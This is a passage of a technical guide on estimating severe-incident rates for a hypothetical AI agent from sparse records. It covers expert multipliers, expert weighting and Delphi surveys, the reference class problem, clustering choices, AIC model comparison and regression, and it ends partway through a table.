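It is best to ask experts for their adjustment as a multiplier, the new agent's rate divided by the group's, with a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. An engineer may have no idea whether severe incidents happen once in ten system-years or once in a thousand, but still have a good sense of whether payments make them more common. A multiplier also cannot produce a negative rate, whereas subtracting a fixed amount could. If better records become available, the analyst can replace the group's rate and keep the multiplier.

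Suppose the experts answer 2, with a 90% range from 0.5 to 8. They think payments probably make the agent more dangerous, but its newer safeguards might more than make up for that. At full weight, the group's record gives a Gamma(6.5, 400) distribution for the rate, with a median of about 0.015. The record gets full weight here because the earlier discount to a quarter weight allowed for unknown differences between the agent and the group, which the experts' range now covers.

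On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding:

log(agent's rate) = log(group's rate) + log(multiplier)

If both terms roughly follow a bell curve, the calculation has four steps:

1. Turn each 90% range into a standard deviation by dividing log(upper/lower) by 3.29, because a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide.
2. Add the logarithms of the two medians.
3. Square the two standard deviations, add them and take the square root. This assumes that the errors in the group's rate and in the multiplier are independent.
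4. Convert back. The limits are the median divided by, and multiplied by, exp(1.645 × standard deviation).

| | Median | 90% range | Log of median | Standard deviation of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's rate | 0.0154 | 0.0074 to 0.028 | −4.17 | 0.41 |
| Multiplier | 2 | 0.5 to 8 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Agent's rate | 0.031 | 0.007 to 0.14 | −3.48 | 0.94 |

The top of the agent's range is about 22 times the bottom, compared with about 4 times for the group's range. The experts' uncertainty accounts for about 80% of the variance. Even if the analyst knew the group's rate exactly, the agent's range would still run from 0.008 to 0.12. It would help much more if the experts could narrow their range to between 1 and 4, which would reduce the agent's range to between 0.012 and 0.08.

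The wide range also raises the mean, because the chance of a multiplier of 8 raises the average much more than the chance of 0.5 lowers it. The group's mean rate is 0.016 and the adjusted mean is about 0.048, so an insurer would expect about three times as many claims as from a system typical of the group, although the experts' central estimate of the multiplier was 2.

The last step is to update the adjusted distribution on the agent's own 20 clean system-years. This requires numerical integration and gives a median of 0.020, with a 90% interval from about 0.005 to 0.07. The clean record lowers the median by a third because the prior is much wider than under complete pooling, where the same record hardly changed the estimate.

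### Dividing the work between experts and records

Quigley and Walls, in *Multivariate Reliability Modelling with Empirical Bayes Inference*, combine expert judgement with records differently. They studied new versions of existing aerospace designs, for which engineers list their concerns and state how likely each one is to be a real fault. Records of earlier designs then show how long such faults take to cause a failure. Quigley and Walls had found that engineers were vague or uncomfortable when asked about timing, partly because of how companies passed service data back to them.

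Suppose the engineers have k concerns of one type, each with a probability q of being a real fault. Let F(t) be the chance that a real fault has caused a failure by time t, according to the records. The chance of no failure from this type of fault by time t is then approximately

(1 − q · F(t))^k

In the paper's example, the earlier design had 171 recorded faults with eight types of root cause, and the engineers' concerns about the new design involved three of those types. Some types had too few faults to show a pattern, so Quigley and Walls partially pooled the types, giving the pooled data the same weight as about 20 faults. If a type has only one recorded fault, which appeared in the second of five time periods, the estimated chance that such a fault appears in that period is 100% from the type's own record and 15% after pooling.

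The same division works for the invented agent. Suppose the engineers see a 15% chance that its payment checks have a serious flaw, and older systems with such a flaw had an extra 0.1 severe incidents per system-year. The expected addition is 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.015, which doubles the group's rate from 0.015 to 0.03. A single multiplier would not show that the agent's actual rate is probably either about 0.115, if the flaw exists, or about 0.015, if it doesn't. Testing the payment checks before release could largely settle which it is. This method leaves out faults nobody has thought of, and a new AI system could have many of those.

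### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

When experts disagree, the simplest solution is to give them equal weight. If their answers are multipliers, the analyst should average the logarithms and convert the result back to a multiplier. Answers of 0.5, 2 and 8 then average to 2, while an ordinary average would give 3.5.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. The experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest.

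Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions each:

| | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored by chance. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so that nobody gains by giving uselessly wide ones. Expert B would get almost no weight, because they were far too confident: half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have held 90% of them.

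The evidence that weighting experts by performance helps is fairly good, though much of it comes from Cooke. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, re-analysed 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a score that combines calibration and narrowness. They gave narrower but less well calibrated answers than equal weights did, so their advantage depends on how much a user values precision.

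Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI. An analyst could ask experts about collisions per million miles in California, or about failures in a developer's unpublished logs. An expert who does well on those questions may still be poor at judging severe incidents, for which hardly any rates are known.

The Delphi method is meant to improve experts' answers before anyone combines them. Experts answer anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds they see the panel's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the rest, and sharing reasons reveals where people have read a question differently. However, agreement at the end is weak evidence of accuracy, because some people move towards the majority without learning anything. An analyst can combine Delphi with Cooke's weights by running the rounds first and then weighting the final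 answers.

### Anchoring, double counting and bias

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. An expert who knows that the group's rate is 0.015 may hesitate to give a multiplier of 10, or may work backwards from a final rate that seems acceptable. The analyst can prevent this by describing the older systems without revealing their incident counts. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess also helps, as does collecting private answers before any discussion.

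Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested whether a cybersecurity expert would simply accept the numbers he was given. They sent him twelve probabilities to review, after replacing three of them and their justifications with false ones. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one expert, and someone who notices a glaring error may still accept a number that is wrong by a factor of two.

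*Double counting* can happen in several ways when experts adjust a rate:

- The analyst has already used autonomy to choose the group. An expert who raises the multiplier because the agent is highly autonomous counts autonomy twice, unless the agent differs from the group in a way the score missed.
- An expert who has seen the agent's clean record may lower the multiplier because of it. If the analyst then updates on the same record, the result is close to what 40 clean system-years would give, when the agent has only 20.
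- An expert may raise the multiplier because the older systems' records miss incidents, while the analyst corrects for under-reporting separately.
- Five experts who have read the same incident report are not five independent sources, so their agreement should not narrow the range much.

Experts should receive a written list of everything the estimate already includes, and they should justify each adjustment by naming a specific difference between the system being assessed and the similar systems in the records.

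*Bias* is a consistent error in one direction. Ferregut, Campos and Kreinovich, in *Reducing Over-Conservative Expert Failure Rate Estimates in the Presence of Limited Data*, state that aerospace experts usually give failure rates much higher than the observed ones. They offer no data for this, but they do propose a correction. For each component, they define k as the true failure rate divided by the expert's estimate. They assume that k varies around a common average with standard deviation σ, and estimate both from the failure records of many components. The relative error of a corrected rate is then

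1/√(n + k²/σ²)

where n is the number of failures the component has had. The experts' estimates therefore add as much information as k²/σ² extra failures. With k = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, that is 25 failures, which reduces the error for a component with five failures from 45% to 18%.

However, the fitting procedure has a flaw. It selects the values that maximize the probability density of the data, but that density grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero if every component has the same k. The formula then gives full weight to the corrected estimates. An analyst would need to set a minimum for σ or give it a prior.

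To apply the idea to AI, an analyst could ask the experts to predict the older systems' incident counts without seeing the records. If they predict 12 severe incidents for S4 to S6 and the true number is 6, the analyst would halve their estimates. With only six incidents, though, the right correction factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.9. Multipliers may need less correction than rates, because an expert who overestimates the danger of every AI system by a factor of two can still be right about how two of them compare.

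### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of the study's harm scale according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for business as usual, in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The top level, catastrophic harm, covers more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. According to the definitions published by MIT FutureTech, which led the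 study, the experts were to use the highest level reached by any of the scale's ten kinds of harm.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval for the panel's average | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 17% to 26% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12% to 22% | 7% |
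| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15% to 28% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12% to 25% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 9% to 18% | 5% to 10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic efforts, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%. Adding these percentages would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could count under several risks.

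Average severity is a poor guide to rare disasters. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates it by weighting each severity level by its probability. A risk certain to cause substantial harm (level 3) therefore scores the same as one with a 50% chance of negligible harm (level 1) and a 50% chance of catastrophe (level 5). In the table, three risks share a score of 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%.

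The panel's probabilities cannot serve as a base rate for a single system because they cover all the AI in the world. Under the Poisson model, a 21.5% chance over five years corresponds to 0.048 catastrophes a year worldwide. Converting that to a rate per system-year would require knowing the world's total exposure, which nobody has measured.

The figures may also be too high. The study acknowledges that its experts are not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each expert rated the risks closest to their own work. It notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities for AI catastrophes, though most of those estimates used a much higher threshold for harm.

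The comparison between the two scenarios may be more reliable than either set of probabilities. For dangerous capabilities, the fall from 21.5% to 12% corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.5 on the yearly rate. If the experts overstated both chances by the same factor, the multiplier would still be roughly right. However, the study left "pragmatic efforts" vague, partly to avoid anchoring responses on a budget figure, so the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

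Other researchers have used the results to set priorities. *Unmitigated* (2026) compares the panel's judgements with the AI risks that companies acknowledge. It uses the business-as-usual figures because it found that companies acknowledge few of these risks. A comparison like this depends mainly on the experts ranking the risks correctly, which is much easier than estimating a rate.

### Expert estimates in AI risk models

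Some recent models of AI misuse start with a base rate and ask experts how AI changes it. Murray and colleagues, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, calculate the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on historical rates and case studies. Experts then estimate how AI would change it, with each question tied to a task from an AI benchmark. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malware if it had access to an AI model and the given task were the hardest that model could reliably solve. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so the analyst can later use a new AI model's benchmark results to look up an estimate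 for it.

The experts follow a variant of Delphi called IDEA, in which they answer privately, discuss their answers and then answer again. For every quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Working through one attack scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity.

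Murray and colleagues weight the experts equally. Each run of their simulation picks one expert at random and takes every quantity from that person, rather than averaging the experts' answers to each question. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, so errors in the same direction compound. An expert who puts each of five steps 20% too high overstates the product by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Mixing different experts' answers within a run would let high and low estimates cancel out, making the final range too narrow.

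The range still leaves out some of the risk. Murray and colleagues note that their experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average outcome rather than the full spread of outcomes, so the model probably understates the risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage. They also treat many quantities as independent, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that had become easier.

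Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers. When they based the same estimate on two benchmarks that test similar skills, the answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The model also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, though the two groups did not fully agree with each other. This shows that the model is fairly consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

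*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Murray, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed who should supply such estimates. The participants thought the best source was people with deep knowledge of both AI and the relevant field, but that such people were very scarce. Skilled forecasters are easier to find, though it is unclear whether they can judge a technical step in a cyberattack. Language models are cheap, but using them to estimate the danger of systems like themselves is circular, and policymakers may not trust the result.

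Jackson and colleagues attribute the reliance on experts partly to inadequate testing, since analysts ask for opinions about whatever existing evaluations fail to measure. Researchers can't check a complete risk model against an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, but they can check parts of it. In one kind of trial, novice hackers attempt a task with and without an AI model. If the AI doubles their success rate when the experts expected a tenfold rise, the analyst should revise that step of the risk model and recheck the experts' other answers.

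## How far does the estimate move when the variables change?

Every estimate for the invented agent so far has started from S4, S5 and S6, because these systems are closest to it in autonomy and coupling. An analyst who compared the systems on other variables could have grouped the agent with different ones and started from a different rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

### One case, many classes

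John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Any individual has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and an event can have a different frequency in each. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, repeats an old example in which this advice doesn't help. In it, Jones is a Texan philosopher, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Neither Texans nor philosophers is the narrower class, because neither contains the other. Franklin calls the problem of combining two such figures unsolved.

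Courts face the same problem. To sentence the drug smuggler Charles Shonubi, a New York court had to estimate how much heroin he had carried through Kennedy airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but toll collectors would have made an absurd reference class. Franklin points out that people know this before they look at any data. We know much less about which properties of an AI system affect its rate of severe incidents.

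Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises whether a probability is treated as a frequency or as a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain a belief. Someone who believes that the agent's rate is 0.015 still needs a reason for basing that belief on S4 to S6 rather than on other systems.

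Hájek suggests that a probability always depends on how we describe the case, so the analyst should state the description along with the number. For the agent, the analyst would report "0.015 per system-year for systems with high autonomy and tight coupling". Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, objects that the description does not determine the number, because two mortality tables can give different death rates for the same kind of person. Similarly, two analysts who agree on the agent's attributes can reach different estimates if they use different numbers of groups or give the group's record different weights.

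Clustering makes the analyst's choice of attributes, scales and number of groups visible, but the analyst still has to make it. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) states that no dataset has a single true measure of dissimilarity, and that changing the variables changes what the clusters mean. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) gives the example of students, whom researchers could group by science marks, humanities marks or social background. No automatic technique can decide which grouping the researchers should want.

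### Adding one attribute

Suppose the analyst also scores each system from 1 to 10 on *maturity*, meaning how long its technology has been in ordinary use. The new agent scores 2.

| System | Autonomy | Coupling | Maturity | Severe incidents | System-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 400 |
| S2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 500 |
| S3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 900 |
| S4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 200 |
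| S5 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| S6 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 150 |
| New agent | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

If the analyst uses maturity alone and asks for two groups, the agent joins S3, S5 and S6. Those three systems have had four severe incidents in 1,100 system-years, a base rate of 0.0036 per system-year, which is about a quarter of the earlier 0.015. The rate is so low mainly because S3, which has little autonomy, accounts for 900 of the 1,100 system-years.

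With a Jeffreys prior, the 90% credible interval is 0.0015 to 0.0077 for this group and 0.0074 to 0.028 for S4 to S6. The intervals hardly overlap. Each interval allows for chance in the incident counts but not for the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong group.

The other maturity group, S1, S2 and S4, has also had four incidents in 1,100 system-years, so maturity does not separate safe systems from dangerous ones here. The clustering algorithm cannot detect this because it never uses the incident counts. The maturity grouping even has a slightly better average silhouette score than the original one, 0.89 against 0.85.

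With all three attributes and three groups, the algorithm leaves S4 on its own and groups the agent with S5 and S6. S5 and S6 have had three incidents in 200 system-years. The base rate is again 0.015, because S4 had the same rate as those two combined, but the 90% interval widens to between 0.005 and 0.035.

An extra variable can change the closest match in real engineering comparisons too. *Reliability Assessment via Combining Data from Similar Systems* compares a hydraulic subsystem, H1, with five variants, H2 to H6. When only the parts are compared, H4 is the most similar to H1, with a similarity factor of 0.95, followed by H5 at 0.94. After engineers agreed on how much the working conditions affected each part, H4 fell to 0.81 and H5 to 0.80, and H2 became the most similar at 0.87. (H3 is very slightly closer to H1 than H2 is by the published distances, which does not match the published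 factors.) An analyst who borrowed records only from the subsystem with the highest factor would have used H2's failures instead of H4's.

### Scales, weights and duplicate attributes

The next table shows the agent's group and base rate for every combination of the three attributes. For each combination, the analyst asks for two groups, once with the raw scores and once after dividing each attribute by its standard deviation.

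| Attributes used | Raw scores | Scores divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 |
| Coupling | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 |
| Maturity | S3, S5, S6: 0.0036 | S3, S5, S6: 0.0036 |
| Autonomy and coupling | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 |
| Autonomy and maturity | S3, S5, S6: 0.0036 | S5, S6: 0.015 |
| Coupling and maturity | S3, S5, S6: 0.0036 | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 |
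| All three | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 | S4, S5, S6: 0.015 |

With autonomy and maturity as the variables, rescaling alone changes the estimated rate by a factor of four. Maturity scores have a standard deviation of 3.0, against 2.7 for autonomy, so maturity has more influence on the distances when the scores are raw. Rescaling changes how much weight each attribute gets, and here even a small change in weight is enough to change the groups.

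Which column is right depends on how much influence each variable should have. *Clustering strategy and method selection* describes a questionnaire in which people rate items from 1 to 10, and for some items nearly everyone gives a score between 4 and 7. Those items may not have interested people, so it can be sensible to leave the scores as they are and let these items count for less. In other cases, a researcher may want every variable to have equal influence.

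The scale within an attribute also matters. Hennig and Liao, whose work the same chapter discusses, grouped people by income, savings and other variables. They used the logarithm of savings because the step from $20,000 to $40,000 matters socially about as much as the step from $2 million to $4 million. Zero has no logarithm, so they first added $50 to everyone's savings. Adding $1 would have left such a wide gap between people with no savings and people with a few hundred dollars that many algorithms would have put those with no savings in a group of their own.

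An analyst who scores AI agents by the largest payment they can make would face the same choice of what constant to add before taking logarithms. With a constant of $1, the gap between an agent with no spending power and one with a $100 limit is about the same as the gap between the $100 agent and one with a $10,000 limit. With a constant of $50, the first gap is only about a quarter of the second.

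The last row of the table includes both autonomy and coupling, which are near-duplicates here, so it counts almost the same information twice. On raw scores, maturity outweighs either one alone but not both together. Adding coupling to autonomy and maturity therefore raises the estimate from 0.0036 to 0.015, although coupling adds almost no information beyond what autonomy provides.

*Model-based Clustering* (2018) mentions removing redundant variables, which also leaves less data to collect. *Clustering strategy and method selection* is more cautious about this. If income and savings are both essential to what a researcher means by social class, it is useful to know that someone is high on both. When estimating incident rates, an analyst has a reason to keep both autonomy and coupling if they cause harm in separate ways, for example if coupling makes a failure spread further regardless of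 the agent's autonomy.

Irrelevant attributes cause a different problem by hiding which systems are similar. On autonomy and coupling alone, the agent is 1 away from S4 and 7.1 away from S3. Including maturity makes both distances about 7.1, so S4 no longer seems more similar to the agent than S3 does. *Model-based Clustering* calls variables that hide groups in this way masking variables.

Adding irrelevant attributes can make the grouping worse. On autonomy and coupling, the typical distance between two systems in different groups is 6.6 times the distance between two in the same group. After standardisation, each irrelevant attribute adds about the same amount to the squared distance between any two systems, whether they are in the same group or not. With ten irrelevant attributes added, systems in different groups would be only about 15% further apart than systems in the same group.

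### How narrow should a group be?

Franklin defines a relevant feature as one that is correlated with the outcome. The ideal reference class contains the cases that share all the relevant features of the new case, but it is often too small to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, describe the same difficulty in life insurance, where the class is empty if an insurer insists on people identical to a customer in every way. Five yes-or-no attributes create 32 classes, so if there were eight severe incidents, at least 24 classes would contain none.

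The choice is between bias and variance. A wide group may have a different rate from the new system, which makes the estimate wrong on average. A narrow group has less exposure, so its observed rate varies more by chance. The expected squared error is

(difference between the group's true rate and the new system's)² + λ/T

where λ is the group's rate and T its exposure. At a rate of 0.015, the chance part is 0.015/400 for S4 to S6 and twice as much for S5 and S6 alone. Even if S5 and S6 matched the agent perfectly, dropping S4 would reduce the error only if S4 pulled the group's rate off by more than 0.006. S4 supplies half the exposure, so its true rate would have to differ from the others' by about 0.012, which is nearly as large as the rate itself.

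We cannot tell from the records whether S4 is that different. S4 had three incidents in 200 system-years, and the other two combined had the same, but with so few incidents, one true rate could still be almost four times the other.

The usual measure for choosing the number of groups is W, the sum of squared distances to the group centres, but it does not help much here. With all three attributes, W falls from 143 for one group to 52 for two, 23 for three and 2.5 for four, which suggests four groups. That would be reasonable for describing the attributes, but it would split eight incidents between four rates. *Model-based Clustering* recommends that analysts choose the variables and the number of groups together, since each choice affects the other.

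### Per year, per task or per user

Changing the unit of exposure can reverse the order of the systems even when the group stays the same. Suppose S4 to S6 also have records of tasks and user-years, where one user-year is one person using a system for a year.

| System | Incidents | Tasks | User-years | Per 100 system-years | Per million tasks | Per 10,000 user-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
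| S4 | 3 | 2 million | 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| S5 | 1 | 5 million | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| S6 | 2 | 3 million | 15,000 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

S6 looks safest per year, S5 per task and S4 per user. All three comparisons are correct. S5 does far more tasks than S4 but has far fewer users.

The unit also affects the forecast. Suppose each installation of the new agent will do 50,000 tasks a year for 100 users. From the group's six incidents, an analyst would expect 0.015 incidents per installation per year if they count system-years, 0.030 if they count tasks and 0.005 if they count user-years, a sixfold range.

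Dividing the number of incidents by a unit of exposure assumes that incidents rise in proportion to that unit, so the unit should match the way the harm happens. Tasks are a good choice if each action carries a small risk of a serious mistake. Users are better if the harm comes from long conversations with vulnerable people. System-years make more sense if outsiders attack every installation about equally often, regardless of how much it is used. A threshold that covers several kinds of harm may need a separate rate and unit for each kind.

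An analyst could also prefer the unit that makes the group's rates most alike, because a group is meant to collect systems with similar rates. Here that would be system-years, but six incidents are too few to rule out a constant rate per task or per user.

### Fixing and reporting the choices

An analyst should choose the attributes, scales, number of groups, exposure unit and severity threshold before seeing the incident counts. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a low figure could decide that maturity matters after seeing that including it lowers the estimate.

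*Clustering strategy and method selection* recommends another check that needs no incident data. The analyst lists pairs of cases whose similarity is clear, then tests whether the distances agree. If engineers had written down that the new agent is much more like S4 than like S3, they would have noticed the problem as soon as maturity made the two distances equal. Still, two honest analysts who each fix their choices in advance can get rates that differ by a factor of four.

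Analysts can report every specification they consider defensible. Of the 14 in the table above, ten give 0.015 and four give 0.0036. This shows readers that the estimate depends on how much weight maturity gets, and they can ask whether it deserves any. Ten out of 14 does not mean that 0.015 has a 71% probability of being right, because the count depends on which attributes the analyst listed. Without coupling, which nearly duplicates autonomy, there would be six specifications, three for each rate.

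A simple average also depends on which specifications are included. It is 0.012 over the 14 specifications and 0.009 over the six. Averaging also hides the disagreement between specifications, since no grouping of these systems produced either number.

### Letting the incident counts decide

The legal scholar Edward Cheng, to whom Franklin was replying, proposed treating the reference class problem as a choice between statistical models. Cheng's preferred tool is a formula such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

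AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of rates the analyst has to estimate, and L is the probability of the observed records at the best-fitting rates. A lower AIC is better, so an extra group has to improve the fit enough to justify its extra rate. Franklin considers the approach respectable but not the only one, and prefers to measure which features correlate with the outcome.

| Grouping of the six systems | Rates estimated | AIC above the lowest |
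|---|---|---|
| S1–S3 and S4–S6 | 2 | 0 |
| S1–S3, S4, and S5–S6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| S1–S2, S3, S4, and S5–S6 | 4 | 4.0 |
| All six together | 1 | 10.3 |
| High and low maturity | 2 | 12.3 |

The original grouping ranks first. The maturity grouping ranks last because it estimates two rates but fits no better than a single rate. An analyst can also average the estimates from all five groupings, weighting each by exp(−difference/2), where the difference is its AIC minus the lowest AIC. The maturity grouping then gets about 0.1% of the weight, and the average stays at 0.015.

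This result counts as evidence only because the analyst chose autonomy and coupling before looking at the incidents. Six systems can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and separating S1–S3 from S4–S6 fits the incident counts best. The AIC is also less reliable with eight incidents than with hundreds, because its justification assumes a lot of data.

Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this view, a set of predictions is useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Höltgen also argues that people should choose the method they expect to be calibrated on the sets of cases they care about.

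Grouping the six invented systems by maturity correctly predicts eight incidents in total. An insurer that covered all six on this basis would collect the right amount overall, but it would badly undercharge S4 to S6, because it would expect only 1.5 incidents from them and they had six. Grouping by autonomy and coupling predicts the right number for S4 to S6 and for each maturity group. This is a good reason to prefer it, although both groupings were fitted to the same records, and forecasting for a new system is harder.

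Roth and Tolbert show that an analyst with enough data can resolve disagreements between models. Suppose two models predict which hospital patients will be readmitted, and their predictions often differ by more than some tolerance. The analyst takes the patients for whom they differ by that much and splits them into two groups according to which model gives the higher probability. In the larger group, the models' average predictions differ by more than the tolerance, so at least one average must be wrong by more than half the tolerance. The analyst compares both averages with the group's actual readmission rate to see which is wrong. Correcting that model makes it more accurate, and the analyst repeats the process until the two models rarely disagree.

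In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 cases are enough to make two fairly accurate models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients. For severe AI incidents, that tolerance is too wide to be useful, since 0.0036 and 0.015 differ by less than that. By the same formula, which leaves out constant factors, a tolerance of half a percentage point would take over 100 million cases. Roth and Tolbert also stress that their method works for large numbers of predictions and cannot settle the probability for one individual, while the developer of a new agent is usually asking about one system.

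### Regression instead of groups

Regression avoids group boundaries by estimating how the rate changes with each attribute:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + β₀ + β₁ · autonomy + β₂ · maturity

An irrelevant attribute should get a coefficient near zero, so the analyst does not have to decide its weight in advance. The records have to supply that weight, which takes many incidents. If an attribute divides the systems into two sets with x₁ and x₂ incidents, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between their rates is about

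√(1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

Suppose the attribute doubles the rate and the two sets have equal exposure. One set will then have about a third of the N incidents and the other two-thirds, so the standard error is √(4.5/N). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs ln 2 to be 2.8 times the standard error:

N = 4.5 · (2.8/0.693)² ≈ 73

Detecting a tenfold effect would take only about 18 incidents. Separating the effects of two attributes with a correlation of 0.95 takes roughly ten times as many incidents as estimating the effect of one alone. If autonomy and coupling each doubled the rate, separating their effects would therefore take over 700 incidents. The invented records contain eight incidents. They show a large difference between S1–S3 and S4–S6, but they are compatible with high maturity tripling the rate or cutting it by two-thirds.

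Prior distributions can make regression possible with less data. *Reliability Assessment via Combining Data from Similar Systems* uses a regression with only one variable, similarity, and a prior that favours a small effect. In its hydraulic example, the subsystem under test had failed once. Including the variants' records, the model estimated an expected time to failure of 168 hours, with a 95% interval from 127 to 223.

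The researchers also tested the method on simulated data, using one failure time from the subsystem of interest and 14 from two similar ones. Over 100 repetitions, its estimates were closer to the truth than those of an older method that mixes the systems' priors. The comparison favours the new method because the data were generated from the same equations it fits. The method also takes the similarity scores as inputs, so a different choice of variables would still change the estimate.

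## How much can sparse records support, and how can the estimate be tested?

With three attributes and three groups, the new agent's reference class is just S5 and S6, which have had three severe incidents in 200 system-years, a base rate of 0.015 per system-year. Without any change in the systems, that rate drops to 0.010 if a reviewer decides that one of the three incidents fell just short of the severity threshold, and rises to 0.020 if the reviewer finds one more that passes it.

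### What a handful of incidents can show

Chance can also change the count substantially. If the true rate is 0.015 incidents per system-year, 200 system-years produce three incidents on average, but there is a 20% chance of at most one, which would give an estimated rate of 0.005 or lower, and an 18% chance of five or more, which would give 0.025 or higher. With x incidents, the standard error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√x of the estimate, which is 58% for three incidents, 35% for eight and 10% for a hundred.

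Real AI records contain about as few severe incidents. Abraham and colleagues rated the severity of self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025 and found that 96% were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial". They gave each of the three a weight of 10 in a severity-weighted series, which rose slightly over time (p = 0.078), and suggested that incidents may be shifting towards greater harm. They also warned that the weighted series can't distinguish much. The trend depends so heavily on three events that it could easily vanish if a rater moved one of them down a level.

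S1's 400 system-years without a severe incident don't show that its rate is zero, and neither do the new agent's 20. At the pooled rate of S1 to S3, which is 2/1,800 or 0.0011, the probability of no severe incidents in 400 system-years is 64%. By the 3/T rule, S1's record only excludes rates above 0.0075, which is twice the average rate of all six systems. An analyst who predicted S2's record from S1 alone, and took the rate to be zero, would have given S2's one incident a probability of zero. Updating the Jeffreys prior with S1's record instead gives that outcome a probability of 19%.

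With no incidents, the estimate also depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior adds half an incident to the count and a flat prior adds a whole one, so the flat prior gives twice the mean rate. After three incidents, its mean is only 14% higher. Atwood and Vaurio likewise note that in reliability data, even a few failures make the result much less sensitive to the details of the prior.

### How much do the systems differ?

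Data from three systems provide even less information about how much rates vary within a group. Let τ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the true rates. If τ is 0, every system in the group has the same rate. If τ is 1, a system one standard deviation above the average has 2.7 times the typical rate. Kolomiiets found close to this much variation among airports.

For a new member of the group, the variance of the logarithm of its rate is approximately

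τ² + 1 / Σ [1/(τ² + 1/xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the number of incidents in system i. The first term allows for the new system's own difference from the group, and the second for uncertainty about the group's typical rate. For S4, S5 and S6, with three, one and two incidents, the results are as follows.

| τ | 90% interval for the new system's rate | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
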